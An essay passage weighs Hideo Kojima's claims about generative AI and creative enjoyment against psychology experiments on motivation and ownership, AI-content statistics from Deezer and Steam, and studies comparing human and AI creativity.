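Many makers don't share Kojima's taste for the process. Writers have long joked that they hate writing but love having written. The solo developer in Germany who defended AI mainly wanted the game to exist. People differ even within one art. Nguyen assumes that some ballet dancers dance mainly for the inner experience, while some social tango dancers perform for onlookers. A maker who dislikes the labour has good reason to welcome a tool that does it.

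Kojima sometimes speaks for himself and sometimes for everyone. He considers prompting a form of creation but doesn't find it very interesting, which is a matter of taste. But "what's fun about drawing" sounds like a claim about drawing in general, and his remark that enjoying the process is what makes a creator is broader still. As a definition, it would wrongly exclude a novelist who dreads writing but produces a masterpiece, and he probably didn't intend it as one. His remarks make more sense as a description of what he loves about his work and a hope that younger people will get to love it too.

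Enjoyment may also be too mild a word for what he means, which sounds more like the experience of Nguyen's rock climber than a relaxing pastime. At a recording of his podcast at the Tokyo exhibition, he said that he might look as if he was suffering when he makes games, but that he wasn't. He then added, "While suffering, I think you'll catch glimpses of me enjoying it", according to GamesRadar+'s *Metal Gear Solid creator Hideo Kojima "might look like" he's suffering*.

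Kojima also cares a great deal about the result. In Automaton West's *Hideo Kojima wants to make the kind of games*, he says, "I cannot put out a game that I don't feel convinced by." He probably wouldn't accept Thorne's trade of a slightly worse dish for a more interesting afternoon in the kitchen. This is consistent with his love of the process. Trying the music again and again excites him, and someone who didn't care whether it was good would have no reason to keep trying. Nguyen's striving player similarly has to want to win, at least until the game is over.

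AI could therefore weaken the pleasure of making pictures even for artists who go on working by hand. It is harder to struggle for a good picture when AI can make an equally good one in a minute, though chess players and climbers evidently stay motivated even though machines can get the same result more easily. Artists who can't do the same will lose something, even if most of their colleagues welcome the help. A studio could let each artist choose whether to use AI, but it would have to give those who work by hand more time.

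## What experiments show about enjoyment when AI or others do part of the making

Kojima expects people to lose some of the enjoyment of making things when a machine does it for them. Psychologists can test this at least in part, usually by measuring intrinsic motivation, which means wanting to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. The simplest way is to ask people to rate their reasons for doing a task. Researchers can also lower the pay step by step until people stop, or leave them alone with the task and see whether they continue without pay.

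Some researchers also measure flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for full absorption in a task. Flow tends to occur when a task is challenging but within a person's ability, and when the person can immediately see the result of each action. Researchers use questionnaires right after a task to ask people how absorbed they were and whether they lost track of time. They also interrupt people at random moments of the day to ask what they are doing and how it feels.

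An illustrator who draws by hand sees the result of each line immediately, so drawing suits flow better than waiting for a generator to return four pictures. But a beginner who can't draw hands may be too frustrated to become absorbed, and some help could bring the task within reach. On this theory, whether the same tool spoils the experience or makes it possible could depend on who is using it.

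### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

Kojima said that the fun of a model kit lies in putting it together. In *The IKEA effect* (2011), Norton, Mochon and Ariely studied how assembling something changes its value to the person who assembled it. They gave 52 American students either a plain storage box to put together or the same box ready-made, then asked them to bid for it. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, so nobody gained by bidding less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. Everyone's box was identical, so the builders weren't bidding more for a design of their own.

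In another of their experiments, beginners folded paper frogs and cranes and bid 23 cents for their own work. Other people bid 5 cents for the same objects and 27 cents for ones that experienced folders had made. The beginners therefore valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued the experienced folders' work.

The researchers then paired up 118 students, gave each a Lego set of 10 to 12 pieces, and had them bid for their own set and their partner's.

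| The student's own set | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Came ready-built | 32 cents | 26 cents |
| The student built it | 84 cents | 42 cents |
| The student built it and took it apart | 43 cents | 29 cents |

Only the students who built a set and left it assembled bid clearly more for their own. The other two gaps could easily have arisen by chance. The last experiment, with 39 people, used storage boxes again. Those who had to stop two steps before the end bid 59 cents, while those who finished bid $1.46.

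Students who took their Lego sets apart had done as much building as those who didn't, so if the pleasure of building were what made a set valuable, taking it apart should have made little difference. Loose bricks can be built again, and an unfinished box still has two steps left to enjoy, but hardly anyone seems to have paid extra for the chance to do more building.

The bids are only indirect evidence about enjoyment, because they measure what someone would pay for an object. A person can enjoy doing a jigsaw puzzle without wanting to buy the pieces afterwards. The sums were also very small, and most of the participants were students.

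Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, looked more directly at the activity itself by measuring how long people chose to continue it. They paid 40 male Harvard students to build Lego Bionicles, 40-piece figures that fit together in only one way. The pay was $2.00 for the first figure, $1.89 for the second, and kept falling, and the students could stop at any time. For half of them, the finished figures collected on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed the same pieces back.

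Students whose figures stayed on the desk built 10.6 on average, while those whose figures were taken apart built 7.2. The typical student in the dismantling group stopped when the pay fell to $1.40, while the typical student in the other group continued until it fell to $1.01. Fast builders made many more figures than slow ones when the figures stayed on the desk, but speed hardly affected how long students continued when the experimenter took the figures apart.

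Both groups followed the same process with the same instructions and pay, and the only difference was what happened to the finished figures. Building became less attractive when nothing was left at the end, even though an eleventh identical Bionicle has little value. This complicates Kojima's claim, because the finished thing seems to be part of what makes building worthwhile.

Kojima could accept this. Even if drawing is the best part, it may only be fun if the picture gets finished. Watching a stranger take your work apart is also unpleasant in itself, but people who do jigsaw puzzles at home break them up without distress because they chose to. The students were paid to follow someone else's assembly instructions, so they are more comparable to Kojima's staff than to a hobbyist building a model kit.

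In their other experiment, Ariely and colleagues paid 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find pairs of letters on sheets of paper, again paying less for each successive sheet. Students whose sheets the experimenter looked over and filed completed nine on average. Those whose sheets the experimenter put on a pile without looking completed 6.8, barely more than the 6.3 completed by students who saw their sheets go straight into a shredder. By not looking at what people make, a studio can therefore make execution work much less satisfying without automating any of it.

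### The task after the AI-assisted one

None of these experiments involved AI, but they suggest that someone who asks it for a finished picture may care little about the result. The students given ready-built Lego had put no labour into it, and they valued it little more than their partner's.

Suqing Wu and colleagues published the largest set of experiments in this area, on motivation and generative AI, in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 and summarised the results in *Harvard Business Review*. Across four studies, more than 3,500 people did tasks such as writing Facebook posts, emails and performance reviews. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did a different one without it, while others did both without it.

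AI improved the work itself, making the performance reviews longer and more analytical and the emails warmer. But when the people who had used AI did the next task alone, they reported 11% less intrinsic motivation on average and 20% more boredom. People who had worked alone throughout stayed about the same. Those who used AI also felt less in control while using it, though their sense of control came back when they returned to working alone.

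These figures describe the task after the AI-assisted one, so they don't show that people disliked writing with ChatGPT. They may have enjoyed it and found the next email dull by comparison. The researchers' explanation is that AI removes the parts of work that take the most thought, which are often the parts that make it stimulating. That would support Kojima, but the 11% figure doesn't measure this effect.

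Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reported the research for Fortune under a headline about employees getting bored with their jobs. The experiments covered only one task followed by another, not a whole job, and office emails are very different from drawing. If the effect did carry over to art, it would weaken the consolation that people who prompt all day can still draw in their free time, because they would find drawing dull afterwards. But hobbies may be different because people choose them, while the participants did not choose tasks such as writing a performance review.

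### Remembering work with and without AI

In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked about creative work more directly. Their first two studies included 201 Americans and 250 Britons, who all used AI at least twice a week. Each person recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, most often writing or visual art, and rated both experiences on scales from 1 to 7.

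Intrinsic motivation averaged 4.9 for work done alone and 4.1 for work done with AI among the Americans, and 4.8 and 4.2 among the Britons. In both countries, positive feelings such as pride and inspiration averaged about 5.5 for work done alone and 4.6 for work done with AI. Guilt and shame were slightly higher with AI but still low. These results fit Kojima's worry, since people remembered working with AI as less enjoyable, though their positive feelings still averaged above the middle of the scale.

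The British participants also rated the AI-assisted works as taking much less effort. When the researchers controlled for effort, the gap in motivation disappeared, but the gap in positive feelings remained. The lower motivation may therefore come more from having less to do than from using AI. Kojima would probably agree, since his complaint is about getting a new version in an instant. The result also suggests that a tool that leaves people plenty to work on needn't reduce their motivation.

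The main weakness is that people chose when to use AI. Somebody might paint a portrait of their daughter by hand and use AI to design a party invitation. They would remember being keener on the portrait, but AI wouldn't be the reason. The kinds of work differed too. In the British study, 59 people recalled a craft or do-it-yourself project made alone, compared with 25 who recalled one made with AI. The motivation scale also covered reasons such as learning and self-expression, which a person can have without enjoying the work much.

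Attitudes to AI could also have affected how people remembered their work. Carson and colleagues point out that people in both Britain and the United States are sceptical of it. In the British study, positive feelings dropped more among people who had recalled their solo work first, which suggests that making the comparison influenced their answers. Japanese game developers, who use AI far more than Western developers, might answer differently.

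People also felt that their solo work contained more of their love. In a third study, the researchers tried to change that feeling by asking half of 200 Americans to think about the parts of their solo work they had felt passionate about, and the other half about the parts they hadn't. This made no clear difference. People apparently still feel affection for something they made by hand when reminded that some of the making was tedious. Kojima's 2025 plan to give AI the tedious tasks might therefore save people less unhappiness than he supposed.

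Carson and colleagues cite a 2025 study of creative writing by Mei and colleagues, in which people found writing with AI less enjoyable and less valuable, although, according to the study's title, AI "boosts performance".

### Whether the result feels like one's own

Many researchers ask about ownership instead of enjoyment. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the feeling that an outcome is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. This feeling can come from controlling the thing, knowing it closely and putting something of oneself into it. A person can claim to be the author of an AI-generated text without feeling that it is theirs.

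People generally feel less ownership of a piece of work the less they contribute to it. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a review of earlier experiments on writing with AI, alludes in its title to a story that Norton and colleagues also tell. When instant cake mixes appeared in the 1950s, American housewives were reluctant to use them because the mixes made baking too easy. Manufacturers changed the recipe to require an egg, and the mixes became more popular, though probably for other reasons as well.

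The experiments reviewed there suggest that a small contribution may not be enough to make a writer feel that a text is their own. People who wrote less of a text felt less ownership of it. Suggestions of whole paragraphs could improve the writing while reducing ownership, and help with ideas reduced it too. Academic writers valued the ideas and content of their work, while creative writers valued its form and language. The sentences may therefore matter more to a novelist than the plan, although writing them would count as execution under Kojima's distinction.

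Some researchers have tried to restore people's sense of ownership by making AI less convenient. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people had to spend more time or physical effort to submit a short prompt. They wrote longer prompts and felt that the resulting text was more their own. When AI suggested words to add, the prompts got even longer, but the sense of ownership didn't increase further. It was more closely related to effort and mental demand than to the number of words.

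The paper suggests that an image generator could similarly require a detailed sketch. *Vibe Interventions* also cites an earlier experiment in which having more influence over a generated text increased users' sense of ownership, while personalising the text did not.

People can also enjoy making something, such as a silly picture with a chatbot, without much caring whose it is. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025), people made internet memes either alone or with a chatbot. Those who used the chatbot had more ideas, put in less effort and felt slightly less ownership of their memes. A drop in ownership is a warning sign for someone who wants to make art for a living, but it doesn't by itself show that people stopped enjoying the work.

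### AI for the whole job or for part of it

Kojima's own example of something that isn't real creation was ordering a piece of music, waiting for it and approving it. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested a similar way of working with 285 students. Everyone wrote a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT on a second day. The researchers assigned them at random to different ways of using it:

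- In the approval group, AI came up with the idea, outlined the story, wrote it and edited it. The students could only accept or reject the results.
- In the planning group, the students did the idea and the outline alone, and AI then wrote and edited the story.
- In the partnership group, students and AI worked together from start to finish.

On the second day, the approval group was the least satisfied with the process. Its members rated the freedom the process gave them to achieve what they wanted at 4.3 out of 7, down from 5.1 when they wrote alone. One felt "super removed from the content of the story". In essays afterwards, the group also expressed less pride in the result. Readers found its stories slightly less interesting than those the same students had written without AI. The approval group took about as long with AI as the other groups did.

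So far this is what Kojima would predict. But the planning group was about as satisfied as the partnership group, even though AI wrote the story. Those students had given up most of the execution work and kept the idea work, as Kojima expects his staff to do, and they didn't seem to mind. For people like them, the loss in his fourth step might be small or not happen at all.

This may not apply to artists. The students took part for bonus credit, and many may not have particularly enjoyed writing sentences. Even in the planning group, one complained that the AI's draft "just didn't have my voice". Someone who became a writer because they love writing sentences would probably miss it more.

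The satisfaction result is also less certain than it looks. The groups differed on the second day, but when Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each group's satisfaction had changed since the first day, the differences were too small to rule out chance. Members of the approval group couldn't contribute even an idea, which is stricter than ordinary prompting. The students also used ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. Some complained that its stories were flat and generic, and they would have less reason to complain about a current model. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the dissatisfaction to last even if the AI writes better, because they think it comes from a wish to use one's own judgement.

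In *PaintCopilot*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a much finer division of the work, using a program that adds brushstrokes to a painting while the artist is still working on it. It can adjust the stroke the artist is drawing, continue with more strokes, fill a marked area or revise earlier strokes, and the artist can stop it or paint over what it did. Ten people aged 23 to 28, three of them professional artists, used it for two weeks, and each made at least three paintings of subjects they chose.

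Participants' average ratings for control and ownership were near the middle of the scale, at 4.4 and 4.3 out of 7, but individual answers varied widely. Five people said they would probably or definitely use the program in their regular work, and three said they probably or definitely wouldn't. One took over when the program covered facial details they had already drawn. Because the program had learned from 3,000 portraits, it treated another participant's landscape as a portrait, and that participant kept adding landscape until the program adjusted.

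Several artists compared the program favourably with image generators. One said that other tools "directly give me a complete result", which then has to be revised, whereas this one let them work step by step. That is close to Kojima's complaint, though it came from someone who liked using AI. Wen and colleagues didn't measure enjoyment itself, and nobody made the same number of paintings without the program for comparison, so we can't tell from the study whether the artists had more or less fun than usual.

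AI can also help artists without doing any of the drawing. *Artly* (2026) describes a program that gives digital artists feedback on their work, based on lessons written by people. Many who tried it said it was the first time they had experienced AI as a support rather than a possible threat. Such a program leaves Kojima's process untouched, but it saves a studio little time, so a company that wants to shorten its schedule is unlikely to buy it.

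### Composers who liked losing control

Music is a good test of Kojima's argument, because composing was his example of trying things over and over. In *Exploring the Needs of Practising Musicians in Co-Creative AI Through Co-Design* (2025), a practising musician enjoyed using AI for a reason Kojima doesn't mention. The musician said that composing had become routine and that the AI system "forced me out of those habits". It produced chords the musician would never have thought of as their own style, and the best part for the musician was giving up some control.

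Composers who tried an AI program inside Cubase, a widely used music editor, also reported novelty and surprise, along with limited control over what it produced. *Evaluating Human-AI Interaction via Usability, User Experience and Acceptance Measures for MMM-C* (Bougueng Tchemeube, Ens and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a positive result overall. Three of the seven authors work for Steinberg, the company that makes Cubase.

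In *Amuse* (2024), songwriters compared two tools that both seem to have included AI. One was designed to give them more say over the chords it suggested. They rated their enjoyment at 6.7 with that tool and 6.0 with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. They felt more in control with the first tool, but were sometimes delighted when the second produced something unrelated to their plan. The study didn't test a version without AI, so it can't show whether AI added to their enjoyment, though they evidently had a good time. The sessions also lasted only about 17 minutes, and surprises may be less welcome during months of work on a game's soundtrack.

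These musicians were still trying things, listening and deciding what to do next. The AI gave them more to react to without ending that process. Their experience counts against a general claim that making music with AI is less fun, but it is consistent with Kojima's narrower objection to ordering a piece and then approving it.

Another person can surprise a composer too, and may do more for their motivation. *From humans to AI* cites an experiment in which people who worked with other people gained creative confidence and motivation, while those who worked with AI showed no significant gain, which would support Kojima's wish to make music with his musicians. A studio that replaces a colleague with AI could therefore make the work less enjoyable for those who remain, even if their own tasks don't change.

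### Beginners and professionals

The best argument that AI can make creative work more enjoyable is that it lets beginners make things they had only imagined. This is plausible, and many people describe their experience that way, but experiments have measured it less often than one might expect.

The meme makers' extra ideas support it slightly. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* also cites experiments in which students were more motivated with AI-assisted teaching than with conventional teaching. In a class, though, AI may help students do the work instead of doing it for them, so these experiments are weak evidence about prompting for a finished picture.

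With AI, Hosanagar and Ahn's students wrote more fantasy, mystery and science fiction, and fewer stories for young adults. The drop in young-adult fiction was largest in the approval group, where AI supplied the ideas, so the students weren't necessarily becoming more adventurous. The weaker writers' stories improved the most, which may have encouraged them, although people who score badly one day tend to do better the next anyway.

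*Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) reports on interviews and design workshops with novice artists. They wanted AI to help them explore ideas, find variety and learn, but they also wanted to keep creative control and worried that AI might limit their personal style.

Experienced people may lose more. Carson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He in which experts making music with AI lost more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices did. One possible reason is that AI takes over the skills and judgements on which experts have built their identity, whereas a novice who can't harmonise a melody gives up nothing when a program does it.

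*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) offers weak evidence of the same pattern for pictures. Five AI professionals and two creative professionals tried a system that lets people steer a generator's assumptions before it produces an image. The creative professionals felt nearly as much agency as the others but less ownership, which they rated 2.75 on average against the others' 3.78. One missed being able to add their own visual material, and the other disliked the interruptions to their creative flow. Two people are far too few to settle anything, but their complaints fit with how artists describe drawing.

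Professional skill still helps when artists use an image generator. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025), 50 professional artists and a matched group of laypeople used the same text-to-image system to copy pictures and to invent new ones. The artists made more accurate copies and had more varied ideas. Artists who move to prompting would therefore still use their skill, which matters for flow because a task that demands no skill soon gets boring. However, these results are about the pictures rather than enjoyment, and an artist can be good at prompting and still find it dull.

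Studies that follow professional artists for months are much harder to find. Wen and colleagues' study lasted two weeks, which is long compared with a single laboratory session, but a new tool can still be interesting after two weeks, and that may be too little time for anyone to become highly skilled with it. An artist might be annoyed in the first week and happy by the sixth month, or the reverse.

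Wen and colleagues' participants also chose what to paint and could ignore the AI whenever they liked. Kojima's worry is mostly about people who may not have that choice. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask artists how much they enjoy their work before their studio adopts AI and several times afterwards, preferably comparing them with a similar team that hasn't adopted it yet. The researchers would also have to follow up with artists who leave, because those who disliked the change most may be the first to go.

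## Whether AI could take the leading role in creative work, and how soon

In the last step of Kojima's argument, AI takes over coming up with the ideas too. He thinks things will be fine "for the next five to ten years", in the translation GamesRadar+ quotes, but that AI might later start playing a key role in creative work. He didn't define "a key role", which could mean that AI makes a large share of what people publish, that it comes up with the ideas and judges the results, or that audiences choose its work over people's. These could happen decades apart, and AI already makes a large share of some kinds of published work.

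### AI's share of what people publish

Music has the best figures, because the streaming service Deezer uses its own software to detect AI-generated tracks. By October 2026, it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Yet these tracks get only 1–3% of its streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Usually, the fraud involves bots playing the tracks so that the uploaders can collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, real plays of AI tracks make up about 0.3% of all streams.

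Deezer's policy helps keep that number low. It leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so listeners have to come across them some other way. Other services may be different. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track in a large collection isn't much, but 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none.

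The best evidence for games comes from Steam, Valve's online shop for PC games, which has required developers to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024. 松本 (2026), in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, reports a Reddit user's count of about 63,600 games released since then.

| Games released in | Share that disclose generative AI |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1.7% |
| 2024 as a whole | 13.2% |
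| 2025 as a whole | 24.0% |
| October 2025 | 26.4% |
| October 2026 | 49.9% |

GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* has slightly different figures, 20.1% for 2025 and 41.0% for 2026 so far, but shows the same steep rise. Using data up to July 2026, fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam* projected that games disclosing AI use would reach half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, but they had almost done so by October 2026. Part of the increase may come from more honest reporting, since Valve rewrote its disclosure rule in January 2026 and some developers added disclosures to older games around that time.

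A disclosure can refer to a single painting or to most of a game, so these figures don't mean that AI made half of October's games. Many of the games that disclose AI also have few players. Among games released in 2026, 47% of those with fewer than ten reviews disclose AI, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000.

fragwyz estimates that AI-disclosing games accounted for 10–27% of sales in late 2025 and 2026, up from 3–6% in 2024. That increase came from the number of games. An AI-disclosing game is only about 55% as likely as another game released in the same month to reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 copies sold, and this ratio hasn't improved in two years. A few hits can also distort the sales figures, because the top 1% of Steam games earn about 94% of the money.

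The same thing may be happening on itch.io, a site where many amateurs publish games. The number of new game pages doubled in two months to about 6,000 a day, but downloads and purchases did not double. When someone asked why, the site's official account invited them to guess.

In music and games, AI already has a key role in what people upload but a much smaller one in what people hear and play. The uploads can still hurt a young developer whose first game has to compete for attention with hundreds of others released that month. AI's role in film and illustration is harder to measure, because people publish them in many places and often don't label the use of AI.

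### Ideas from people and ideas from AI

Kojima's forecast was about the creative work itself, so it matters more whether AI can have good ideas. Psychologists often measure one part of this ability with the Divergent Association Task, in which a person lists ten words that are as different from one another as possible. Software then estimates how similar the meanings are in each of the 45 pairs. The score is 100 × (1 − the average similarity), so an average similarity of 0.19 gives a score of 81. That is about the average for the 26,585 people used for comparison in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026).

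*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with language models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models scored higher than the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of people. An early version of Shen and Uzzi's *Human versus Machine Creativity* (2026), titled *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, found that people and models scored about the same on average, but people were ahead among the highest scores.

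The test is a crude measure of creativity. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues increased the randomness of GPT-4's answers, its average score rose to 85.6, higher than 72% of people's scores. A program that picked ten words at random from a dictionary would probably also score well, even though it couldn't design a game.

The test also scores each list separately, so the scores don't reflect how much the models repeat themselves from one list to the next. GPT-4-turbo put the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. A studio may like the idea a model gives it, but other studios may have received much the same one.

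Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, the largest with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and had each write 700 lists. Larger models scored higher, but each tenfold increase in size added less than the one before. The pattern was the same when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) used a version of the word test that also scores whether the answers are appropriate. They found that advanced models tend to give appropriate but less novel answers, and they suspect that the training that makes models helpful also makes them more conventional. If so, companies could perhaps train a model differently for creative work, so these results don't show that AI has reached a limit.

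*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 341 ideas from 114 human teams with 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents, in which several copies of a language model discussed a problem with one another. The teams worked on six problems, including plastic waste, employees who keep leaving and an imaginary "sorry pandemic". Five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing which came from AI, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score.

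| Average rating | Human teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Usefulness | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Creativity | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Creativity, top 5% of ideas only | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The AI ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on creativity than the human ones, a very large gap for an experiment of this kind. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, about 93% of the AI ideas would score above the human average. AI was also ahead among the best ideas, unlike in the word test. The models included GPT-4.1 and o3, both from 2025, and current models are considerably stronger.

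The AI teams did some judging as well. In one arrangement, GPT-4.1 agents repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the earlier ones, which raised their average creativity score from 0.21 without discussion to 0.31. But a good answer to a business problem fits in a paragraph, and a rater can judge it in a minute. None of these experiments tested whether AI can do what a game director does, which is to judge whether thousands of pieces belong together, over several years and often before most of them exist.

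*Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) finds that people are still ahead of AI in visual creativity. That result may not last, since newer image generators are much better than Stable Diffusion, an early one.

If AI passes the average person well before it passes the best, Kojima's own job is among the safer ones, but his staff are more exposed. An artist who moves to idea work because AI can draw may be excellent at art but only average at thinking up games, in which case AI could catch up with them within a few years of the move.

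### Games that a model generates

AI has come closest to designing play itself with models that generate gameplay. Microsoft researchers, who published work on one such model in *Nature* in 2025, began by interviewing 27 game developers, according to Nature Asia's *AIツールが創造的なビデオゲーム開発を支援*. The developers complained that existing AI tools didn't produce enough different ideas. They also said they need to keep adjusting each part of a game as they design it, which is the same trial and error that Kojima enjoys.

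The researchers then trained a model called WHAM (World and Human Action Model) on seven years of human gameplay from *Bleeding Edge*, a 3D multiplayer fighting game. WHAM learned how the game responds to players without anyone programming the rules into it. It could generate new gameplay sequences that followed those rules and varied in level design, and developers could change the results and generate again. The researchers thought such a model was unlikely to be the end point of the design process, and recommended it as an aid to designers.

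WHAM could only do this because people had already designed *Bleeding Edge* and played it for years. That fits Kojima's earlier description of AI as a racing driver following a recording of somebody else's lap. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, doesn't need recordings of one specific game. A person describes a place in a prompt and can then move around in it, while the model generates each new picture in response to the controls. At first these places stayed consistent for only a few minutes.

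A game needs more than a place to walk around in. Somebody has to decide what the player wants there, what gets in the way and why it is fun to try again. Kojima's first *Metal Gear* depended on the decision that the player should avoid the guards. A language model would probably suggest such a rule if asked, but a designer usually finds out whether a rule is fun by watching people play.

Few published games use AI for this sort of work. We Love It's *AI Disclosures* reports that, of the 18,364 released games that disclose AI on Steam, 65.6% used it for 2D images, 5.2% for brainstorming and prototypes, 2.2% for content that AI generates during play, and 0.8% for designing levels or worlds. The figure for brainstorming is surely too low, because Valve's rule mainly covers material that reaches players, and many developers told GDC that they brainstorm with AI. The low figure for levels is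 more informative, since players do see those.

### What audiences choose, with and without a label

Many people can't recognise AI music by ear. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, people in eight countries heard two AI songs and one real one, and 97% couldn't tell the difference. If passing meant sorting all three songs correctly, someone guessing at random on each song would have had a 12.5% chance, but only 3% of people passed. This suggests that some of the songs misled people, although the 97% may also include many who answered that they didn't know.

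Listeners can fail to spot an AI song without preferring it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) measured preference directly, using short passages of prose in the style of particular authors. In the study, 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts training and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 comparisons between pairs of passages. When the AI worked only from a prompt, the trained readers favoured the human writers about six to one for style and eight to one for quality. General readers had no clear preference on style but preferred the AI on quality, choosing its passages in 50–62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

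*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports that AI did even better after training on authors' books, when readers preferred its passages to those of expert writers. This is impressive, but the AI was imitating styles that the original authors had invented, and Kojima had already expected AI to succeed at imitation.

A studio's art director is more like the trained readers, and may reject work that most players would be happy with. If AI takes a leading role in entertainment, it may be because companies follow the taste of those players.

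When psychologists randomly label the same pictures, people usually rate a picture lower if it is labeled as made by AI. On Steam, among games with at least 50 reviews, those that disclose using AI average 77% positive reviews, compared with 83% for the others. The disclosure may put people off, or developers who rush their games may use AI more, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

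The Indie Game Awards withdrew their Game of the Year prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* after its developer, Sandfall Interactive, confirmed using some generative AI. GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year* mentions the case. The judges objected to how the game was made, not to its quality.

Ordinary buyers seem less strict. The $660 million includes *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* and *Stellaris*, two popular games whose store pages disclose the use of AI. Their sales aren't evidence that players want AI to lead, because large teams of people made both games and AI's part in them may be small.

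In the 2026 Deezer survey of 9,000 people, 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 60% wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts. But 61% of streaming users were curious enough to listen to such music at least once, and only 41% wanted to filter it out. In a distinction that resembles Kojima's, 54% would find it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% would accept the artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track.

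These answers describe what people say they want. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the demand for labels, because it licenses its detection software to other companies. Before the end of 2026, it plans to let users remove AI music from their search results, which will be a better test. If few users do so, their objections are probably weaker than the survey suggests.

### Hayakawa's view and other forecasts

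Hideki Hayakawa runs the games business at Konami, Kojima's former employer, and expects AI to change much less than Kojima does. His remarks appeared in a company report, and Đorđe P (2026) covered them in English in October 2026 in *Konami president Hayakawa believes AI “won’t bring a significant change”*. Responding to the common belief that AI will let almost anyone make games, Hayakawa doubted that this would change the market much, because game engines and tools for players to build their own content had already made it easier to get started.

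That claim is narrower than the one in GamesRadar+'s *Konami president says AI won't have a "significant" effect on game dev*. Hayakawa thinks AI may well make production more efficient, and he calls new technology an opportunity for new kinds of games. The Steam figures so far partly support him. AI has helped fill Steam with games, but a few hits still earn most of the money.

His main reason is that games come from teams, and new kinds of play come from mixing the ideas of people with different backgrounds, a "chemical reaction" he says is hard to replace. Hu and colleagues' experiment offers a rough test of this. A single GPT-4.1 averaged 0.25 for creativity, while its best team arrangement averaged 0.30, so AI agents can also gain something by discussing ideas. But giving the agents different personas didn't make them more or less creative, so pretending to have different backgrounds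 evidently doesn't replace having them. The AI teams still beat the human ones easily, which weakens Hayakawa's argument, at least for problems that fit in a short discussion.

Many others expect AI to matter sooner. GamesRadar+ describes most games executives as far more optimistic about AI than Hayakawa. According to an Automaton headline, Ken Kutaragi, who created the PlayStation, has suggested that the games industry hasn't caught up with AI's progress. In music, a study by CISAC, an international body for authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that AI could put nearly a quarter of creators' income at risk by 2028. Half of the people in Deezer's 2026 survey thought that AI would play a significant part in making music within ten years, roughly Kojima's time frame. In the United States, that share fell 11 percentage points in a year, to 51%, even as the technology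 improved.

Kojima's estimate of five to ten years is also much shorter than the 50 or 100 years he had earlier said AI would need to create art. The two estimates are compatible because the shorter one is about when trouble might start. If both are right, there would be at least 40 years in which AI could do most of a studio's idea work without making anything Kojima would call art.

### Whether five to ten years is about right

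Kojima's estimate will be wrong if AI takes a key role in creative work within five years, or if it needs well over ten. Whether he is right depends heavily on what he meant by a key role.

| Meaning of a key role | The estimate is too long if | The estimate is too short if |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes much of what people publish | uploads count, since AI has already reached this point in music | only what people hear or play counts, and AI's share of that stays small |
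| AI supplies and judges the ideas | AI can choose a game's concept, direct the revisions and satisfy experienced designers who don't know it did so | newer models go on beating average people but not the best ones, and lose track of long projects |
| Audiences choose AI's work | people keep choosing it after they have seen the label | AI-disclosing games go on succeeding about half as often as others |

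Kojima's estimate was already out of date when he gave it, if measured by uploads. He probably wouldn't mind, since a composer can still enjoy the work when other people upload thousands of songs that nobody plays.

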